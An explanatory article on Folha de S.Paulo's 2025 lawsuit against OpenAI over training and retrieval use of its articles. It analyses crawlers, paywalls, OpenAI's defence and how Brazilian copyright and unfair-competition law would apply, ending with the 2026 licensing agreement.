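# Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI and the 2026 agreement that ended it

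## Folha, UOL and how ChatGPT uses news articles

On 20 August 2025 the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, for copyright infringement and unfair competition (winning customers by dishonest means). On 25 May 2026 OpenAI announced a commercial agreement with the newspaper's publisher, Grupo Folha, and the internet company Grupo UOL, and Folha dropped the suit.

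Folha's lawsuit was Brazil's first high-profile case on generative AI and copyright, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The first major Generative AI and copyright case in Brazil*. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Intellectual Property Newsletter* reports that Folha alleged OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them in full, bypassing the paywall.

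### The newspaper and the portal

Folha is a São Paulo daily with a national readership. The Frias family has controlled it since 1962 through the company Folha da Manhã. In 2019, BloombergQuint reported in *Billionaire Ousts Sister as Top Editor of Brazil’s Largest Paper* that Luiz Frias, his sister Maria Cristina Frias, and their brother Otavio's widow, Fernanda Diamant, each held 33 percent of the company. Those stakes may have changed since.

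UOL, short for Universo Online, is a web portal with its own newsroom. Luiz Frias founded it in 1996, seven years after he took charge of Grupo Folha. Its businesses now include digital content, online education, cloud services and payments, according to *Executive Officers*, an investor page from PagBank, the payments company that UOL controls. Folha's website still has a UOL address.

It is less clear how much of one company the other owns. BloombergQuint described UOL as Folha's parent company and Luiz Frias as UOL's majority owner. Folha's articles about PagBank include a line on UOL's shareholdings, and in Folha de S.Paulo's *PagBank aumenta atividade bancária e lucro sobe 7%, para R$ 611 milhões* (2026) that line mentions only a minority holding. The overlap in management is clearer. According to PagBank's *Board of Directors*, Maria Judith de Brito is the principal executive officer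 of Grupo Folha, a vice president of the UOL group and the chair of PagBank's board. Below that level, Folha and UOL have separate leaders, and OpenAI (2026) quoted a chief executive and an editor from each in its announcement of the deal. Even so, Folha and UOL, which both signed the deal, probably did not decide independently that OpenAI's offer was a good one.

Folha earns its money from subscriptions and advertising. A digital subscription is cheap by international standards. The *Termo de Referência* (2026) of Brazil's environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima), which budgets for newspapers for its press office, lists the price as R$18.21 a month, or R$218.52 a year. Print circulation has been shrinking for years. The Rio Times (2022), using figures from the industry's circulation auditor, the IVC, reported that Folha's had fallen from 66,188 copies to 55,881,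 the steepest drop among the 15 newspapers it compared. Folha has since left the IVC's audit, so the IVC publishes no newer figures for it.

Market conditions are not encouraging for the newspaper either. The Reuters Institute's *Brazil*, the country chapter of its annual survey of news habits, reports that 15% of respondents paid for online news in 2026, down five percentage points from 2023. Newspapers took 1.4% of Brazilian advertising spending, against 41.3% for television and 40.6% for digital media, which probably includes newspapers' websites. Almost as many respondents used AI chatbots for news every week (13%) as paid for online news.

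UOL's portal is largely free to read and relies on advertising, along with subscriptions to various online services. The payments business, PagSeguro, is far larger. PagSeguro Digital's *Consolidated financial statements* (2026) give total revenue and income of R$20.4 billion for 2025. PagSeguro, which trades in New York and uses the brand PagBank, has outside shareholders, so UOL cannot treat that money as its own, and nothing suggests that Folha can.

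### One article, followed through training

ChatGPT can use news articles in two ways. In training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of text so that it learns to produce text. In retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches current web pages or a publisher's feed when a user asks a question and writes the answer from them.

In an invented example, Folha publishes an 800-word article about Santa Rita do Vale, an imaginary town where the bus company billed the council for 31 buses that never left the depot.

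Before anyone can train a model on this article, a program has to collect it. The program requests the page from Folha's server, as a reader's browser would, and saves the first copy. An AI developer may make that copy itself or may get the article from a site that reposted it or from a public web archive such as Common Crawl. Software then removes the menus and advertisements, discards duplicates and writes the remaining text into a data set, making further copies in the process. Finally, it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number.

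During training, the model receives the words "31 buses that never left the" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "depot", the next word in the article, a probability *p* of 0.02. The loss, a measure of the prediction's error, is −ln *p*, or about 3.9. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss, and then adjusts them all very slightly. If *p* rises to 0.03, the loss falls to about 3.5. The program repeats this process for the other tokens in the article and for an enormous number of other texts.

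The model keeps the sum of all these small shifts. The data set is a separate collection of files that the developer can keep or delete. If someone asks ChatGPT a year later how transport fraud works in small Brazilian towns, the Folha article may slightly influence the answer. That influence won't produce a link or credit, because the weights don't record which texts changed them.

OpenAI gave its own account of this in its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan that it filed with Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, on 16 August 2026, ahead of that year's general elections. The company wrote that training adjusts numerical values to reflect learned patterns, and that the resulting models do not operate as databases containing retrievable copies of the training data. This is a company's description of its own product, in a filing about elections rather than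 copyright, and it covers only the finished model. The copies that went into the data set exist whether or not the model can reproduce them.

The statement also does not mean that a model never reproduces text from its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first *Harry Potter*, although the models tested had not memorised most books. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) had earlier shown that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more of the passages that are repeated often in their training data.

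So if the bus story appeared only once, on one website, a model would probably not reproduce it word for word. It would be more likely to reproduce a famous Folha investigation that dozens of sites had copied. OpenAI is right that nobody can look up an article in a model, but the right prompt may still get the model to output a passage from one.

### The same article, followed through retrieval

On Wednesday a user asks ChatGPT why the mayor of Santa Rita do Vale is in trouble. The model finished training months ago, so Tuesday's article cannot have been in its training data, and ChatGPT has to search for it.

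The system searches an index, a stored catalogue of pages that a crawler has already visited, or it opens Folha's page when the user asks a question. With some publishers, it can read from a feed instead. Folha and UOL now share news with OpenAI in real time, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*. Each of these routes puts a copy of the article, or passages from it, on OpenAI's servers. The system adds that text to the model's input along with the user's question, and the model uses it to write an answer.

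The model's weights do not change. The model can no longer access the article's text once the conversation ends, though a copy may remain in the index or in the company's logs. The user sees a few sentences about the 31 buses, normally with a link to Folha. In the compliance plan, OpenAI describes ChatGPT search similarly, as a function that searches the web when necessary and gives answers that "may include" links to relevant sources.

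Retrieval is the more immediate commercial worry for a publisher. Folha could not point to a loss on a given day from training on the bus story, but a good summary on Wednesday morning might satisfy a reader who would otherwise have opened the article, seen its advertisements and perhaps subscribed. However, a system can log which article it fetched and how often, which gives the two sides something to count if they want to agree on a price.

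When ChatGPT prints several paragraphs of an old Folha article verbatim, it can be hard to tell whether the text came from the model's weights or from a page the system had just fetched. If the article is newer than the model's training data, only retrieval can explain the copy. Some plaintiffs now plead both kinds of copying. WikiHow, a publisher of how-to guides, sued OpenAI in New York on 21 August 2026, alleging that it copied material both to train ChatGPT and to "ground" its outputs, meaning to base answers on fetched text, according to IPWatchdog's *WikiHow Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT’s Use of Its How-To Library* (2026).

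### Crawlers, robots.txt and paywalls

A crawler, or bot, is a program that copies web pages automatically, an activity also known as scraping. Well-behaved crawlers identify themselves by name, and a website can address them by name in a file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers which pages they may not collect. A newspaper that wanted to appear in ChatGPT's search answers but to stay out of OpenAI's training data could write this:

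```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. The two names belong to separate OpenAI crawlers, and OpenAI states in its documentation for website owners that the two settings are independent. A third name, ChatGPT-User, is for visits triggered by a user's question.

| Name in robots.txt | What OpenAI uses it for | What happens if a site refuses it |
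|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collecting pages that may go into training | The refusal signals that OpenAI should not train its foundation models on the site's content |
| OAI-SearchBot | Finding pages for ChatGPT's search answers | The site drops out of search answers but can still appear as a navigational link |
| ChatGPT-User | Opening a page in response to a user's request | Possibly nothing, since OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" |

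If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI reserves the right to crawl it once and use the results for both training and search. Keeping the two uses separate then depends on OpenAI handling the pages as promised after collecting them, which a publisher can't check from its server logs.

On 9 December 2025, while Folha's suit was pending, OpenAI removed wording that had indicated its ChatGPT-User agent would comply with robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI's reasoning is that a person, not an automatic crawl, starts the visit. This argument has some merit, since a browser does not consult robots.txt either. But a browser shows its user the newspaper's page, including the advertisements, while ChatGPT may show a summary.

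Publishers quickly began refusing OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, once they had the option. OpenAI documented the crawler in August 2023, when ChatGPT had already been public for nine months. Before then, a newspaper had no OpenAI crawler to name in its robots.txt file. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot by the end of August, up from none, and 578,000 by November. A refusal applies only to future crawling of the publisher's own site, so it does not remove articles from existing data sets or cover copies on other websites.

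Robots.txt is also only a request, which crawlers can ignore. For this reason, specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* advises publishers to keep subscriber content behind a login. OpenAI tells advertisers that its crawlers respect robots.txt rules, and describes the file as one of several layers of protection that a crawler may have to pass.

A paywall, which limits articles to paying subscribers, is another such layer, and its strength depends on how the publisher builds it. Some websites hold the article back until the reader logs in, so a crawler without an account gets only the headline and perhaps a first paragraph. Others send the full text to every visitor, partly because search engines need it to rank the page, and use a script in the browser to hide it. A program that does not run the script gets the whole article.

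"Bypassing a paywall" can therefore mean quite different things, from using a login without permission to reading what the server sent. The code behind Folha's PagBank article contains a setting named "desliga:paywall" ("switch off paywall") with the value "false". This suggests that the newspaper can turn off the paywall for individual articles, but it does not show which kind of paywall Folha uses.

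### Copyright, licence and fair use

The legality of this copying is a separate question from whether a website tried to prevent it. Copyright gives an author or publisher the exclusive right to control copying and other uses of an original work. It covers the wording of the bus story but not the fact that 31 buses stayed in the depot. A licence is permission to use protected work, usually for payment and within stated limits. Fair use is an open-ended defence in United States law that allows some unlicensed uses.

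OpenAI relies heavily on fair use in the United States. Its ongoing commentary, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, includes a post of 30 October 2026 titled "Fair use benefits everyone". Brazil has no equivalent doctrine, so OpenAI could not simply use the same defence in São Paulo.

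## Folha's lawsuit of August 2025 and OpenAI's defence

Folha tried to negotiate with OpenAI in 2024, the year before it sued. According to Peq42's *Brazilian news portal “Folha” Sues OpenAI for Unfair Competition and Copyright Infringement*, a blog post that retells Folha's own report in English, the talks stalled and OpenAI never answered the newspaper's last email. Peq42 blames OpenAI for the breakdown, repeating Folha's view.

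### The filing and the sealed file

Folha filed the suit in a São Paulo court on Wednesday 20 August 2025. (Peq42 gives the date as Wednesday 21 August, but the 21st was a Thursday.) Lawyers Taís Gasparian and Monica Galvão spoke for the newspaper. In a passage of the complaint quoted by Reuters and repeated in MediaPost's *Brazilian Newspaper Files Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, Folha accused OpenAI of building its tool on other people's content "without authorization and without paying any compensation".

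OpenAI had responded to the lawsuit by 18 November 2025, when Wolters Kluwer published a commentary on the case by five researchers, including Miguel Alvarenga and Luca Schirru. By then the court had imposed a confidentiality order, which keeps most of the case file from the public. The commentary's one paragraph on OpenAI's response is probably the fullest public account of the defence.

Folha had asked for an injunction to make OpenAI stop using its articles immediately, before any judgment. No ruling on that request or other interim decision is publicly known from the nine months before the agreement of May 2026 ended the suit. Folha would have had good reason to announce a win, so its silence may mean that the judge refused the injunction or had not yet decided. The confidentiality order could also explain the silence.

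Most of the known public evidence comes from a report published by Folha, the plaintiff. Reuters quoted the complaint directly, but the claims it relayed about ChatGPT's behaviour also came from Folha and its lawyers, and none of them is based on a published neutral test.

### Scraping without consent

Folha alleged that OpenAI developed ChatGPT by scraping the newspaper's website without consent. It argued that this infringed its rights, including the reproduction right, which is a copyright owner's exclusive right to make copies. Peq42 describes two pieces of evidence, a count from Folha's access records and a list of websites in a code repository.

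According to the count, "GPT bots" made more than 45,000 visits in July 2025, or about 1,450 a day. Folha says all of them were for training. The phrase "GPT bots" is ambiguous, since only one of OpenAI's three crawlers, GPTBot, is meant for training. When OpenAI launched GPTBot, it told website owners that letting the crawler in "can help AI models become more accurate", Jones (2023) reported in Fortune. If all 45,000 visits came from GPTBot, they are strong evidence that OpenAI was gathering Folha's pages as possible training material. If some came from ChatGPT-User, those visits were on behalf of people who had just asked a question.

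The number of visits also does not show how many articles a crawler obtained, because the crawler may request the home page hundreds of times in a month, and server logs normally include requests that the server turned away. A count from July 2025 cannot show what went into the versions of ChatGPT that people were using when Folha sued, because OpenAI had to collect the training data for those models earlier.

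The repository helps fill that gap. OpenAI employees maintain it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Folha, a list there includes the UOL domain, which hosts the newspaper's website, among the main sources of ChatGPT's training data. The list is better evidence than the log in one respect, since it comes from OpenAI's own staff and concerns material already used to train a model. But the domain covers the whole UOL portal, including UOL's own newsroom, so the list can't show how many of the pages were Folha's. Peq42 also omits the list's date and the model version it describes.

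Even with these gaps, it is likely that OpenAI copied at least some Folha articles. In the known parts of its defence, OpenAI does not deny collecting them. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether collecting the articles and training on them was infringement.

### Passages without a link

Folha also alleged that ChatGPT, given suitable prompts, reproduced exact passages from the newspaper's articles without linking to the original. Folha argued that this infringed a different right, communication to the public, which lets a copyright owner decide who may make a work available to an audience.

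The accounts differ on how much ChatGPT allegedly reproduced. Wolters Kluwer mentions excerpts. Peq42 describes complete reproductions and summaries, including some of subscriber-only articles, and MediaPost describes full articles reproduced on the day Folha published them. The difference matters because readers who get the full text have no need to visit Folha, while those who get two sentences of an investigation may still want the rest.

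Folha's test prompts and the resulting answers would settle much of this by showing how hard it was to get the text, but they are not public. If an ordinary question about the news produced a whole article, many ChatGPT users were probably reading Folha without paying. If the prompt had to include the article's opening paragraphs, few users would have got the rest by accident, although the output could still infringe copyright.

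The New York Times had given more detail when it sued OpenAI in December 2023. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the complaint included examples of the models producing text that closely resembled particular Times articles. OpenAI called such exact quotation a "rare bug" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*). That explanation may hold for old articles that a model memorised during training, but it cannot account for a model quoting an article that Folha published the same morning.

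Two months after Folha settled, Brazil's newspaper association, the Associação Nacional de Jornais (ANJ), issued a guide titled *Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Conteúdos Jornalísticos* (2026). The guide recommends that newspapers identify and save clear cases of unauthorised use in case they go to court.

### Paywalls and bot instructions

According to Folha, OpenAI bypassed the newspaper's measures to keep crawlers out. Wolters Kluwer lists these as paywalls and "protocols instructing bots not to collect data", which presumably means robots.txt. Gasparian told Reuters that OpenAI visited the website every day.

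The 45,000 visits support the claim that OpenAI accessed the site "daily", but they don't show that it "bypassed" Folha's restrictions. To prove that OpenAI ignored its robots.txt instructions, Folha would need a dated copy of the file and log entries showing that GPTBot later received pages the file disallowed. The press accounts contain neither. To prove that OpenAI bypassed the paywall, Folha would have to show that its server withheld the full text from non-subscribers and that OpenAI got the text anyway. Showing that ChatGPT can reproduce a subscriber-only article would not be enough, because the text might have come from a website that had reposted it.

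The New York Times, CNN, Reuters and the Chicago Tribune blocked GPTBot within weeks of its launch in August 2023, according to Jones. If OpenAI collected material from Folha before that month, it cannot have broken a rule addressed to GPTBot by doing so.

Folha's log count could also weaken its own case. The newspaper could count these visitors because they identified themselves, and a server can refuse a crawler that does so. So either Folha's server was turning GPTBot away and the log counted the refusals, or the newspaper was relying on asking crawlers to stay away, which they could ignore. The first would weaken the scraping claim, and the second would weaken the claim that OpenAI had broken through a barrier, though not the claim that it lacked permission. ANJ's guide repeats a warning from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, that a publisher is giving its journalism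 away if it does not actively control bots in its content delivery network (the servers that pass its pages to visitors).

### Lost readers

In its unfair competition claim, Folha argued that ChatGPT generates summaries and answers that replicate its reporting, which lets people get the core of the news without visiting its website. As a result, the newspaper said, it loses traffic, advertising revenue and subscriptions.

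The unfair competition claim does not require verbatim copying. In the invented example of the 31 buses, an accurate three-sentence summary would divert a reader even if every word were new. Wolters Kluwer points out that the claim also does not depend strictly on whether copyright protects the material. That may be why Gasparian made it central to her public statements and described even the daily crawling as unfair competition.

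This allegation also has the least public evidence. Folha's lawyers said that OpenAI was taking its audience, but the known accounts of the suit contain no figures for lost visits or cancelled subscriptions. Even if traffic had fallen, Folha would have had to show how much of the fall ChatGPT caused, since readers also leave for social media and Google's summaries.

OpenAI holds the most useful records, which show what people asked and what ChatGPT answered. In its own case, The New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, partly, according to OpenAI, to look for users trying to get around the newspaper's paywall. OpenAI opposed the demand as an invasion of its users' privacy, but lost and complied with the court's order. Nothing public indicates that Folha obtained similar records in São Paulo.

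### What Folha asked the court to do

Folha asked the court to order OpenAI to stop collecting and using its articles, immediately through the injunction and permanently in the final judgment. It also asked for compensation, leaving the court to set the amount later in the case.

Folha's most drastic request was for the court to order the destruction of the models involved in the infringement. It relied on Article 106 of Brazil's copyright act, which allows courts to order the confiscation or destruction of tools used to infringe. Folha was asking the court to treat a language model as such a tool, like a pirate's printing plates or disc copiers. Wolters Kluwer describes this as a new use of the remedy.

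In practice the two are quite different. A printing plate for a pirated novel has no other use, while Folha's articles were a tiny fraction of the text used to train ChatGPT. OpenAI could not simply remove the articles' influence from the model's weights. To comply fully, it would have had to delete each affected model and train a replacement on data without the articles.

For the same reason, the request could have been useful to Folha even if a judge was unlikely to grant it. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing a model would cost OpenAI US$500 million and that Folha had a 1 in 200 chance of winning such an order. Removing that risk would be worth US$2.5 million to OpenAI, in addition to anything it paid for the articles. It is not known whether this affected the later negotiations.

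Other Brazilian newspapers may soon make the same threat. ANJ's guide includes template terms of service under which a publisher may go to court to have its articles removed, along with the data sets, models and parameters derived from them.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI mainly argued that training could not have violated Folha's reproduction right because its model does not keep copies of the articles. It was answering the scraping allegation, and it later made a similar argument to Brazil's electoral court. But the argument concerns the finished model, and Folha was also complaining about the earlier stage, when a crawler copied its pages and software wrote them into a data set.

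The argument has not always succeeded, even for the finished model. In 2025 a German court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), the court found that training ChatGPT on the lyrics and then outputting them both infringed copyright under German law. The decision does not bind Brazilian courts, and it concerned lyrics, which a model is more likely to memorise than an ordinary news story because they are short and appear on many websites.

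OpenAI next questioned whether training counts as reproduction. It argued that its analysis of a text is transitory and uses the text only as data, that is, for its ideas, which copyright does not protect. This argument is stronger than it may seem. A model trained on an enormous number of texts has mostly learned general things, such as how Portuguese sentences work and how municipal contracts tend to go wrong, and no single article contributes much to that.

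But the model learns ideas through their wording, which is what copyright protects. With the bus story, the program adjusts the weights to make the exact word "depot" more probable. If the article had said "garage", the adjustment would have been different, although the idea would be the same. Whether the analysis is transitory depends on how long OpenAI keeps its data sets. A copy that lasts a few seconds in a computer's memory is easier to describe as transitory than a file that engineers reuse for the next model.

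*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* reports that in the United States, OpenAI's lawyers call training "paradigmatic transformative fair use" because models learn statistical patterns and do not copy content in order to redistribute it. An American court can accept that OpenAI copied the articles and still excuse the copying. In São Paulo, where OpenAI could not rely on fair use, it used much the same description of training to argue that no reproduction had taken place. This position is harder to defend because a single stored copy could be enough to defeat it.

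The company also argued that Folha's articles report facts, which nobody owns. This is a good defence against part of the complaint about summaries. If a ChatGPT summary includes, in different wording, the fact that 31 buses never left the depot, Folha can't object by claiming to own the number. The defence is weak against the complaint about exact passages, because a journalist's sentences are not facts, and a newspaper also publishes columns and reviews. It also doesn't defeat the unfair competition claim, since Folha could argue that OpenAI was taking its readers unfairly even if every sentence in the summary was free to use.

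Finally, OpenAI argued that blocking its models from using such material would hurt users and set a precedent that could harm other developers and hold back innovation. This is an objection to the remedies more than an answer to the allegations, and its strength depends on the remedy. Destroying a model would affect everyone who uses it, but an order to leave out one newspaper would probably make little difference to most users, who would get answers based on other sources.

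Outside court, OpenAI used a similar argument against a Brazilian AI bill, PL 2338, which would require payment for copyrighted material used in training. According to Peq42, Nicolas Robinson Andrade, OpenAI's Latin America director, compared the payments to a tax on chair making that only Brazil would levy, and said that chair factories would naturally go elsewhere. The comparison leaves out Folha's main complaint, because a chair maker pays for its wood and OpenAI, according to Folha, had not paid for the newspaper's articles.

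### Articles from the same day

OpenAI's known arguments don't address the claim that the company bypassed paywalls and bot instructions, or Folha's allegation that ChatGPT reproduced full articles on the day they were published. Wolters Kluwer gives only OpenAI's main points, so the sealed response may address both.

OpenAI's defence does not address the same-day allegation. This is a serious omission because most of the defence is about training, and only retrieval can explain a copy of an article published that day. Whether the model's weights contain copies doesn't matter in that case, since the system had already retrieved the article when it generated the answer.

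OpenAI could have adapted some of its arguments by saying that the fetched copy is temporary, or that a summary repeats only facts. Neither argument would help much if ChatGPT displayed a full article, because the system would have copied the article and shown it to a member of the public, which is what Folha's communication claim was about. Such a claim is also easier to prove than one about training, because Folha would need only the article, a dated ChatGPT answer and a comparison of the two texts.

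Publishers elsewhere were beginning to treat retrieval as a separate wrong. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* describes it as a distinct class of infringement claim and cites as an example the suit The New York Times filed on 5 December 2025 against Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from current web pages. Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun had sued Perplexity by the time MediaPost wrote about Folha's case. In Brazil, ANJ's model terms now explicitly prohibit retrieval, even by a system that has already been trained and uses only fragments or summaries. Folha announced its own suit against Perplexity on 24 August 2026, according to Meio & Mensagem's *Folha abre processo contra a Perplexity AI* (2026).

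With OpenAI, Folha settled the matter by contract, in the agreement of May 2026.

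## How Brazilian law applies to the dispute

Folha dropped the suit without any publicly known ruling on whether OpenAI had broken Brazilian law. A judge in São Paulo would have started with the copyright act, Law 9,610 of 1998. The act predates large language models by two decades, but parts of it fit the dispute closely, mostly in Folha's favour.

### Copying and storage

Article 29 requires the author's "prior and express" authorisation for any use of a work, and gives ten examples. The first is reproduction, in whole or in part. The ninth is "inclusion in a database", along with computer storage, microfilming and similar archiving. The tenth is any other existing or future use. Wolters Kluwer notes that, because the list is open, steps in training may need permission even if they do not count as reproduction.

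The ninth example describes almost exactly the step of storing articles in a data set, which comes before the model is trained. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's argument that its model keeps no copies, because a judge could accept everything OpenAI said about the finished model and still find infringement.

OpenAI's claim that its analysis is transitory does not help it much either. Article 5 of Brazil's copyright act, *Lei 9610* (1998), defines reproduction to include "any permanent or temporary storage by electronic means". Article 30 exempts some short-lived copies, such as those a browser makes to display a page, but only when they are made in the course of a use that the rightsholder has authorised. The exemption therefore covers a subscriber who opens an article, but a company that collects the same article for training would first have to show that it had permission, which Folha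 denied giving.

The word "express" also weakens any argument that Folha consented by leaving its pages open to crawlers, because failing to block GPTBot is not express authorisation. The missing evidence about Folha's robots.txt file therefore matters less to the copyright claim than it might seem.

OpenAI's best reply is that Article 29 covers only uses in which somebody reads or hears what the author created. On this view, the ninth example is meant for archives that people consult, which would explain why microfilm is on the list, and a program that calculates the probability of the word "depot" is not reading the news article in any relevant sense. This is a reasonable account of why Congress wrote the provision, but the wording does not limit it to archives for human readers, so a judge would have had to add that limit.

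Folha would also have had to prove that it owned the articles. Article 36 gives a newspaper's publisher the economic rights in unsigned pieces, unless a contract provides otherwise, but not in signed ones. For columns and bylined reports, Folha would have needed to show that its contracts with the writers transferred the necessary rights.

### Ideas and news facts

Article 8 is more useful to OpenAI because it excludes from protection both ideas and "the industrial or commercial use of the ideas contained in works". OpenAI could argue that this fairly describes training, since a company training a model makes commercial use of what the articles contain and has no interest in selling the articles themselves.

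Folha could answer that a right to use ideas does not include a right to copy the text to get at them. An engineer who reads about the 31 buses may build and sell software that detects fraudulent bus contracts, but the engineer's employer may not photocopy Folha's archive for the whole department. Folha's reading seems better, because almost every protected work contains ideas, and an exclusion that let people copy a work to reach them would leave little for copyright to protect.

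The articles keep any copyright they have even if they are called "data" and included in a data set. Article 7 of the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 9610* (1998), the lower house's consolidated text of the act, protects a database for the way its maker selects or arranges the contents. This protection does not cover the data inside, but it leaves any copyright in the individual items intact.

OpenAI's point about facts is stronger. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, is in force in Brazil and does not protect news of the day or facts that are mere items of press information. Sérgio Branco, a director of the research institute ITS Rio, described the consequence at a hearing on 3 August 2026, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). He said that finding out the facts is journalism's largest cost, yet an AI system can quickly reproduce the economic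 result of the work without copying its wording.

A judge applying these provisions would probably have treated both building the data set and displaying whole passages to users as restricted acts. Folha's copyright would usually not have covered a summary in new words.

### Exceptions and the 2011 ruling

OpenAI would then have needed an exception. Articles 46 to 48 list uses that don't infringe copyright, including quotation, parody and copies for visually impaired people. None mentions training or text mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The provision on small excerpts doesn't fit, because a crawler takes the whole article. Another lets newspapers and periodicals reprint each other's news items if they name the source, but it doesn't fit either, because OpenAI is not a newspaper and would be using the articles in a data set rather than an edition.

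However, the list of exceptions is not necessarily complete. In 2011 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, STJ), the highest court for questions of federal statute, ruled for the Catholic archdiocese of Vitória in a case that no exception covered. The archdiocese had played music at a free religious celebration in a school, and ECAD, the body that collects music royalties, had demanded payment.

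A later judgment, the STJ's *REsp 1.371.835*, quotes the reasoning that the exceptions in Articles 46 to 48 are examples, that courts must interpret them in line with fundamental rights, and that the three-step test is the criterion for recognising others. Under that treaty rule, an exception must be limited to special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and not harm the rightsholder unreasonably. The decision was unanimous, according to Fairbanks and Souza's *Precedentes judiciais e o paradigma das limitações aos direitos autorais*. It came from one panel of the court and does not formally bind a judge in São Paulo, but it gave OpenAI a way to argue for an unwritten exception without relying on fair use.

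The facts of the case are less favorable to OpenAI. The archdiocese charged no admission and sold nothing that competed with the music, whereas OpenAI sells subscriptions to a product that answers questions about the news. OpenAI could have invoked other fundamental rights in Brazil's constitution, such as access to information. But the constitution also gives authors the exclusive right to use their works, and Folha could have argued that a newspaper needs income to keep informing the public.

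### The three-step test applied to training

OpenAI would have needed to define its special case for training narrowly. An exception for copying anything on the web to build a commercial product would have failed, but one limited to statistical analysis of lawfully accessible text, with safeguards against reproducing it, would have had a better chance. Branco pointed out at the hearing that the European Union has adopted rules for text mining, but a legislature wrote those rules. A Brazilian judge would have had to invent the conditions, including whether and how publishers could refuse.

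The second step depends largely on what counts as normal exploitation. OpenAI could argue that newspapers make money by selling articles to readers and advertising space next to them, and that a file on a training server doesn't take any readers away. Folha could reply that selling articles to AI companies has become a normal business too. Slides the Senate published, *Impactos na comunicação social da IA Gen*, name Folha's competitor *O Estado de S. Paulo* as an example of licensing.

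Folha's argument is partly circular. Publishers can sell training licences partly because AI companies fear losing in court, so the market's existence doesn't prove that publishers were entitled to payment. Still, treaty practice favours Folha. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on an American law that let many bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The panel included in normal exploitation any market that could plausibly become important to rightsholders. Training licences would now easily meet that description.

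On the third step, OpenAI could argue that one newspaper contributes so little to a model that not paying it causes it no unreasonable harm. This argument has some force if the court looks at Folha alone, but much less if the court considers the effect of every AI company copying every newspaper on the same terms, which is the usual way to judge an exception.

Wolters Kluwer concludes that training large commercial models without authorisation and payment is "very difficult to justify" in Brazil, because the use is commercial and may harm rightsholders' economic interests. That is probably right. The 2011 ruling makes the defence possible, but a court would have had to extend it from a free church celebration to commercial use by one of the world's most valuable companies.

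### The three-step test applied to retrieval

If ChatGPT fetches the bus story on Wednesday and writes three sentences about it in its own words, with a link, the answer may not need an exception because it repeats facts. Article 47 also permits paraphrases that are not true reproductions of the original. But the system must first copy the article onto OpenAI's servers, and that copy needs a separate justification.

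OpenAI could compare the copy to a search engine's, because it is made in order to produce an answer, the reader sees little of the original wording, and the link may bring Folha a visitor. OpenAI arguably has a better case on the first step here than in training, because the system copies a particular page to answer a particular question.

The second step is harder. Folha sells access to the day's news, and ChatGPT uses the article for much the same purpose as a subscriber would. León (2026) reports in *Avanço da IA corrói financiamento do jornalismo profissional no Brasil* that AI summaries in search engines are reducing visits to Brazilian news sites because some users no longer click on the links. The report mainly concerns Google, so it doesn't measure Folha's losses to ChatGPT, but it shows that this kind of harm does occur. The result might depend on factors such as how long the answer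 is, whether it omits something worth clicking for, and whether the article was behind a paywall.

If ChatGPT prints the whole article, the defence almost certainly fails. The answer replaces the article Folha sells, and the user has no special purpose that requires all 800 words. A shorter exact passage might qualify as a quotation under Article 46, but only if it is used for study, criticism or debate and names the author and the source. Folha alleged that ChatGPT gave exact passages without a link, so OpenAI could have met the attribution requirement only if the text of the answers named the writer and the newspaper.

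Although training attracted most of the attention, Folha's strongest copyright claim was against same-day copies produced through retrieval. Its claim against short summaries, which also came from retrieval, was one of its weakest.

### Unfair competition

Folha's other legal basis, unfair competition, could have covered some of those summaries. Article 195 of the Industrial Property Law, Law 9,279 of 1996, makes it a crime to use "fraudulent means" to divert another business's customers. A business can also sue for damages without a criminal case. Article 209 allows such suits over acts of unfair competition that the statute doesn't list, if they tend to harm someone's reputation or business.

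The claim depends on the meaning of "fraudulent" and on what a court would accept as unfair. All competitors try to divert customers, and a rival newspaper can lawfully take some of Folha's readers by reading the bus story, confirming it and publishing a better version. Folha would have needed to show that OpenAI took readers dishonestly, for example by getting past the paywall, ignoring instructions to bots or presenting Folha's reporting as ChatGPT's own answer. Public evidence of the first two is weak, which matters more here than under Article 29, where lack of permission is enough.

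OpenAI could have objected that Folha was trying to use another statute to obtain what copyright law denies it. Copyright law deliberately leaves facts free, and a general ban on summarising other people's reporting would give newspapers control over facts. A weaker objection is that the two companies don't compete, because one makes a general-purpose assistant and the other a newspaper. That would have been hard to maintain when many Brazilians already used chatbots for news.

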